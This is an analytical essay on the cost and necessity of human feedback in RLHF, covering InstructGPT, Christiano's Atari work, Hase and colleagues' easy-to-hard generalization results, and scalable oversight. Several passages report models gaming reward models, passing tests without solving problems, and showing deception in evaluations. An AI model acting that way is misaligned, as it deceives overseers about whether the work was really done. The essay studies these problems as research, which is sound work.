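The plans mostly concerned reinforcement learning, where a model makes far more attempts than people can watch. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning ran for 256,000 episodes, each with one response to one prompt. Having people score every response, at two minutes each, would have taken 8,533 hours and cost about $171,000 at $20 an hour.

That cost is only about one and a half times the middle estimate for the rankings that trained the reward model. The comparison hardly depends on the assumed pay. To rank four to nine outputs for each of 33,207 prompts, labellers had to read between 133,000 and 299,000 outputs, and the training run produced 256,000. For a single run, the reward model saved at most about half of the reading and may have saved none.

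The saving was far larger for Christiano and colleagues in 2017. Their Atari agents took 50 million steps at 15 steps per second, or about 926 hours of play. People saw 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, or 0.55% of the total, which reduced the footage they had to watch by a factor of about 180. Christiano and colleagues put the reduction at about three orders of magnitude, so they must have counted differently, but the reward model made the project possible on either count.

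| | Atari agent, 2017 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An untrained network | GPT-3, tuned on demonstrations |
| Attempts in one training run | 2 million clips | 256,000 responses |
| Clips or responses that people judged | 11,000 | 133,000 to 299,000 |
| Attempts per item judged | About 180 | 0.9 to 1.9 |
| Hours to judge every attempt | 926 | 8,533 |
| Cost of judging every attempt | $6,700 at $7.25 an hour | $171,000 at $20 an hour |
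| Computing for the run | $25 | About $29,000 |
| Judging cost divided by computing cost | About 270 | About 6 |

The last row shows most clearly how pretraining changed the problem. An agent trained from scratch has to learn what the controls do, so much of its play during training is hardly worth a person's time to judge. GPT-3 could already write, so nearly any response gave a labeller something to prefer or reject. Text takes longer to judge than game play, and judging every response by hand would have taken more hours in total, but it would no longer have cost hundreds of times as much as the computing.

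Whether the method worked on language also depended on pretraining. In mid-2017, Christiano tried it on language models with help from Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI. These models predated the transformer, the design that GPT-3 uses, and the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. More labels would probably not have made it work. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues adapted the version of Olmo 3 with random weights, it learned almost no mathematics.

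The reward model was still worth having in 2022. The training algorithm needed scores for 512 responses before it could continue, and 40 people working at two minutes per response would have taken 26 minutes to score each of the 500 batches in a run. OpenAI also trained three sizes of model, each with and without pretraining text mixed in, which makes six runs and about 1.5 million responses. Scoring those by hand would have cost about a million dollars, while a single reward model served for all six runs. Reusing it raised the saving to between 5 and 12 times the amount of reading that labellers did. People are also less consistent at giving absolute scores than at making comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues had found with the robots.

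### Whether comparisons were needed at all

Christiano has since played down how much RLHF added, writing in 2023 that imitation "works nearly as well". In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good dialogues. If so, the labels that mattered were the ones in the table above that took less work, about 1,000 hours on the middle estimate.

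A commenter disagreed, arguing that good dialogues are painful to produce and give the developer less control over details such as keeping the model away from controversial statements. The commenter cited Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot for Bing, which had seemed too badly behaved to sell. But the argument depends on a guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF.

The InstructGPT results are better evidence. Labellers preferred its responses to those of the model trained only on demonstrations 73.4% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with Christiano's "nearly as well", at least for labellers' preferences. But he may have been thinking of commercial value, and a product can succeed even if its responses are second best.

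The reward model also has a weakness that more labels don't easily fix. It predicts what raters tend to like, and a response can please a rater without being right. In a passage that Willison (2024) reposted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" and said that a model trained against it for too long soon learns to game it. He added that nobody had convincingly shown large-scale reinforcement learning with real rewards in an open domain. DeepSeek and others have since done it for problems with checkable answers, but there is still no such check for Karpathy's example of summarising an article.

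A reward model can therefore judge a million responses when people can reliably judge only ten thousand. But it also learns their mistakes, so if people can't tell which of two responses is correct, it gives the higher score to whichever one they wrongly prefer.

### Easy labels for hard questions

One way around this is to train a model only on tasks that people can judge and hope it does as well on the rest. Hase and colleagues tested how well this works, using questions that people had already sorted by difficulty.

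| Dataset | Questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school science | 4,521 | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 |
| MMLU, five science and mathematics subjects | 1,746 | High school | College |
| StrategyQA, yes-or-no trivia | 2,290 | 1 or 2 facts to combine | 4 or 5 facts |
| GSM8K, word problems | 8,792 | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps |

They also used other measures of difficulty, including an expert's rating, the length of the question and how well smaller models could learn the answer. These measures often disagreed about which questions were hardest, so a result that holds for all of them is more convincing than a result for one.

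For each measure, the researchers gave a model either easy or hard questions with their answers, and then tested it only on hard ones. In the main experiments they put eight or ten examples in the prompt of Llama-2-70b. In others they trained a small set of added weights, or a simple classifier on the model's internal state, with 160 examples. They summarised the results as the supervision gap recovered:

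$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

All three terms are accuracy on hard questions, and "unsupervised" means the model is given no examples. If the model scores 50% without examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, then easy examples recover 80% of the gap.

The recovered share was usually between 70% and 100%. On ARC and MMLU, easy examples in the prompt worked as well as hard ones. On MMLU, the share was close to 100% for Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The result was weakest on GSM8K, where a model with added weights trained on shorter problems did worse on long problems than one trained on long problems, although the two did equally well on the full range of problems.

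Earlier experiments had found the opposite for BERT, a language model from before GPT-3, which did worse on difficult common-sense questions after training on easy data than after training on hard data. Hase and colleagues thought the newer models behaved differently because they had learned much more in pretraining, and did not think the examples taught new skills. Their explanation would support the view that pretraining reduced the need for labels.

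They also did not think the examples only showed the answer format. They tried prompts with trivially simple questions in the same format as the real ones, and accuracy still depended on how hard the examples were. This is a small piece of evidence against the strictest reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis, in which any well-formatted example should work.

### When easy labels are the better purchase

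Hard questions cost more to label, and their labels contain more mistakes. Hase and colleagues cite a finding that people who have a doctorate or are studying for one get up to 40% of some specialised physics questions wrong, even though the questions have objective answers. Hase and colleagues therefore asked which kind of data a developer with a limited budget should buy.

First they assumed that a hard question costs twice as much to label as an easy one, so that 40 easy labels cost as much as 20 hard ones. At equal cost, training the simple classifier on easy labels gave better accuracy on hard questions more often than not. Then they assumed that hard labels are wrong twice as often as easy ones. On MMLU, easy labels were the better choice once 10% of them and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

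Those ratios are plausible but modest. Specialists at Mercor earn up to 100 dollars an hour, perhaps five times as much as a general labeller. A larger price difference would favour easy labels even more, as long as the easy questions carry over equally well. It would also count against the idea that developers should buy far fewer, far more expensive labels.

### How far the carry-over reaches

The benefit shrank when the easy questions became very easy. With examples in the prompt, high-school questions recovered nearly all of the gap on college questions, eighth-grade questions recovered 74%, and third-grade questions recovered 57%. Third-grade science was surprisingly helpful for college physics, but the share recovered fell by nearly half over about ten years of schooling, and the plans were for work that no person can judge. Part of the drop may be due to the difference in datasets,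 since the school questions came from ARC and the college questions from MMLU.

Hase and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit of the design. They needed correct answers to the hard questions to calculate the gap, so people must have been able to answer them. The experiment imitates a world where nobody can label hard questions, but its questions come from ordinary textbooks and exams. The models may even have seen some of them, with answers, in pretraining. A few easy examples might then be enough to get a model to produce a memorised answer to a hard question.

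A high recovered share can also mean that neither easy nor hard labels mattered much. The "hard" score came from a model given only ten examples, or at most a few hundred. If months of expert supervision could raise that score much further, the gap measured against the higher score would be wider, and easy examples would recover less of it.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for a person supervising a system more capable than themselves. Hase and colleagues point out that the choice of baseline matters a great deal. For example, a weak model might score 40%, while a strong model scores 55% without training on any labels, 58% after training on the weak model's labels, and 60% after training on correct ones. The weak labels then recover 90% of the gap if it is measured from the weak model's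 score, but 60% if it is measured from the strong model's initial score.

Later results on mathematics suggest that gains on easier problems do not carry over indefinitely to harder ones. Sun and colleagues found that training on about a thousand solutions was enough for medium competition questions, but even 20,000 did almost nothing for the hardest. A program can check the answers to all these questions, so the failure on the hardest ones was not due to the lack of a way to judge answers. It shows that success at one level of difficulty is poor evidence about a much higher level.

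Neither Hase and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues trained a model against a judge that it could fool. A model given ten examples in a prompt has no opportunity to discover what the judge overlooks, while reinforcement learning gives it thousands of opportunities. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that when developers first scaled up such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found ways to pass tests without solving the problem, and OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations. He still thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable.

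### Volume

The number of labels constrained agents that learned from scratch, as the planners said, but they largely removed that constraint themselves. By 2017, Christiano and colleagues were already reporting diminishing returns from further reductions in the number of labels. Pretraining removed most of the remaining constraint, at least for assistants that do familiar work.

The charge that the plans overestimated the need for human feedback is therefore only partly fair. In 2018, Leike and colleagues called the amount of feedback an open question and suggested that a capable agent might already have learned the relevant concepts. The people who told Christiano that the approach was impractical were the most wrong. The planners do seem to have missed how early this prior learning would help. They imagined an agent that was already effective in the world, but GPT-3 only predicted text.

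To measure how much pretraining contributed, someone could tune versions of one base model, saved at different points in pretraining, on sets of 100 to 50,000 labels of the same kind. Every run should get the same number of updates, because longer training has confounded several earlier comparisons. If the number of labels needed to reach a fixed score falls steadily as pretraining continues, pretraining replaced labels. If it stops falling at some tens of thousands, developers still need that many labels however good the base model is.

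### Expertise

Expertise got less attention in the early plans, but it has become the more expensive problem. Leike and colleagues expected demonstrations to require experts, while ordinary people could give feedback on results. Developers now pay experts for both. InstructGPT provides little evidence here because its labellers generally skipped items they were not qualified to judge.

Hase and colleagues give some reason to doubt that all this expert work is necessary, but each of their questions had a single short answer that a program could check. A doctor's advice to a patient can go wrong in ways that such questions do not reveal. A fairer test would compare three copies of the same model. A developer could spend 100,000 dollars on each of the first two, buying 1,000 hours of specialist labelling at 100 dollars an hour for one and 5,000 hours of easier labelling at 20 dollars an hour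 for the other. The third would get no new labels. Other specialists would then grade all three on real cases without knowing which was which. If the copy with easy labels matched the one with expert labels, expertise would not be the binding constraint in that field. If the copy without new labels matched both, buying either kind of label would bring no benefit.

### Judging what people can't evaluate

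The plans hold up best on this point. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues warned that a robot rewarded for making a room look clean could hide the mess. Developers with plenty of test results have seen models do much the same thing, passing their tests without solving the problem.

The planners had proposed remedies, such as having two models debate a question in front of a human judge, or splitting a task into parts that a person can check. Christiano admitted in the comments to a "big miscalculation" about these. He had expected them to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but that estimate was too low by about two orders of magnitude. While he overestimated how much early language models could contribute to judging, many others in those years were too pessimistic about learning from human feedback at all.

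Leike has argued that the difficulty is manageable because many tasks are easier to evaluate than to do, and he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that these include alignment research. In later posts about automating that research, however, he wrote that most of it is not very crisp and takes research taste to evaluate. People can supervise the vaguer problems only weakly, and he hoped that progress on oversight would let automated researchers take these on too. These views can both be true, since judging a proposal may be easier than inventing it but still too hard to do reliably.

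Testing this requires tasks that people can't judge at the time but whose answers come out later, such as predicting the results of laboratory experiments. Researchers could train one reward model on comparisons of simple predictions, which labellers can check, and another on the unpublished results of difficult experiments. They would then use each reward model to train a copy of the same model on difficult predictions, and score both copies once new results came in. They should vary the amount of reinforcement learning, because a reward model that works for a hundred updates may fail after ten thousand. If the copy trained using easy comparisons kept up with the other throughout, people could supervise at least some work that they can't evaluate. If its reward rose while its predictions got worse, buying more easy comparisons would not help.
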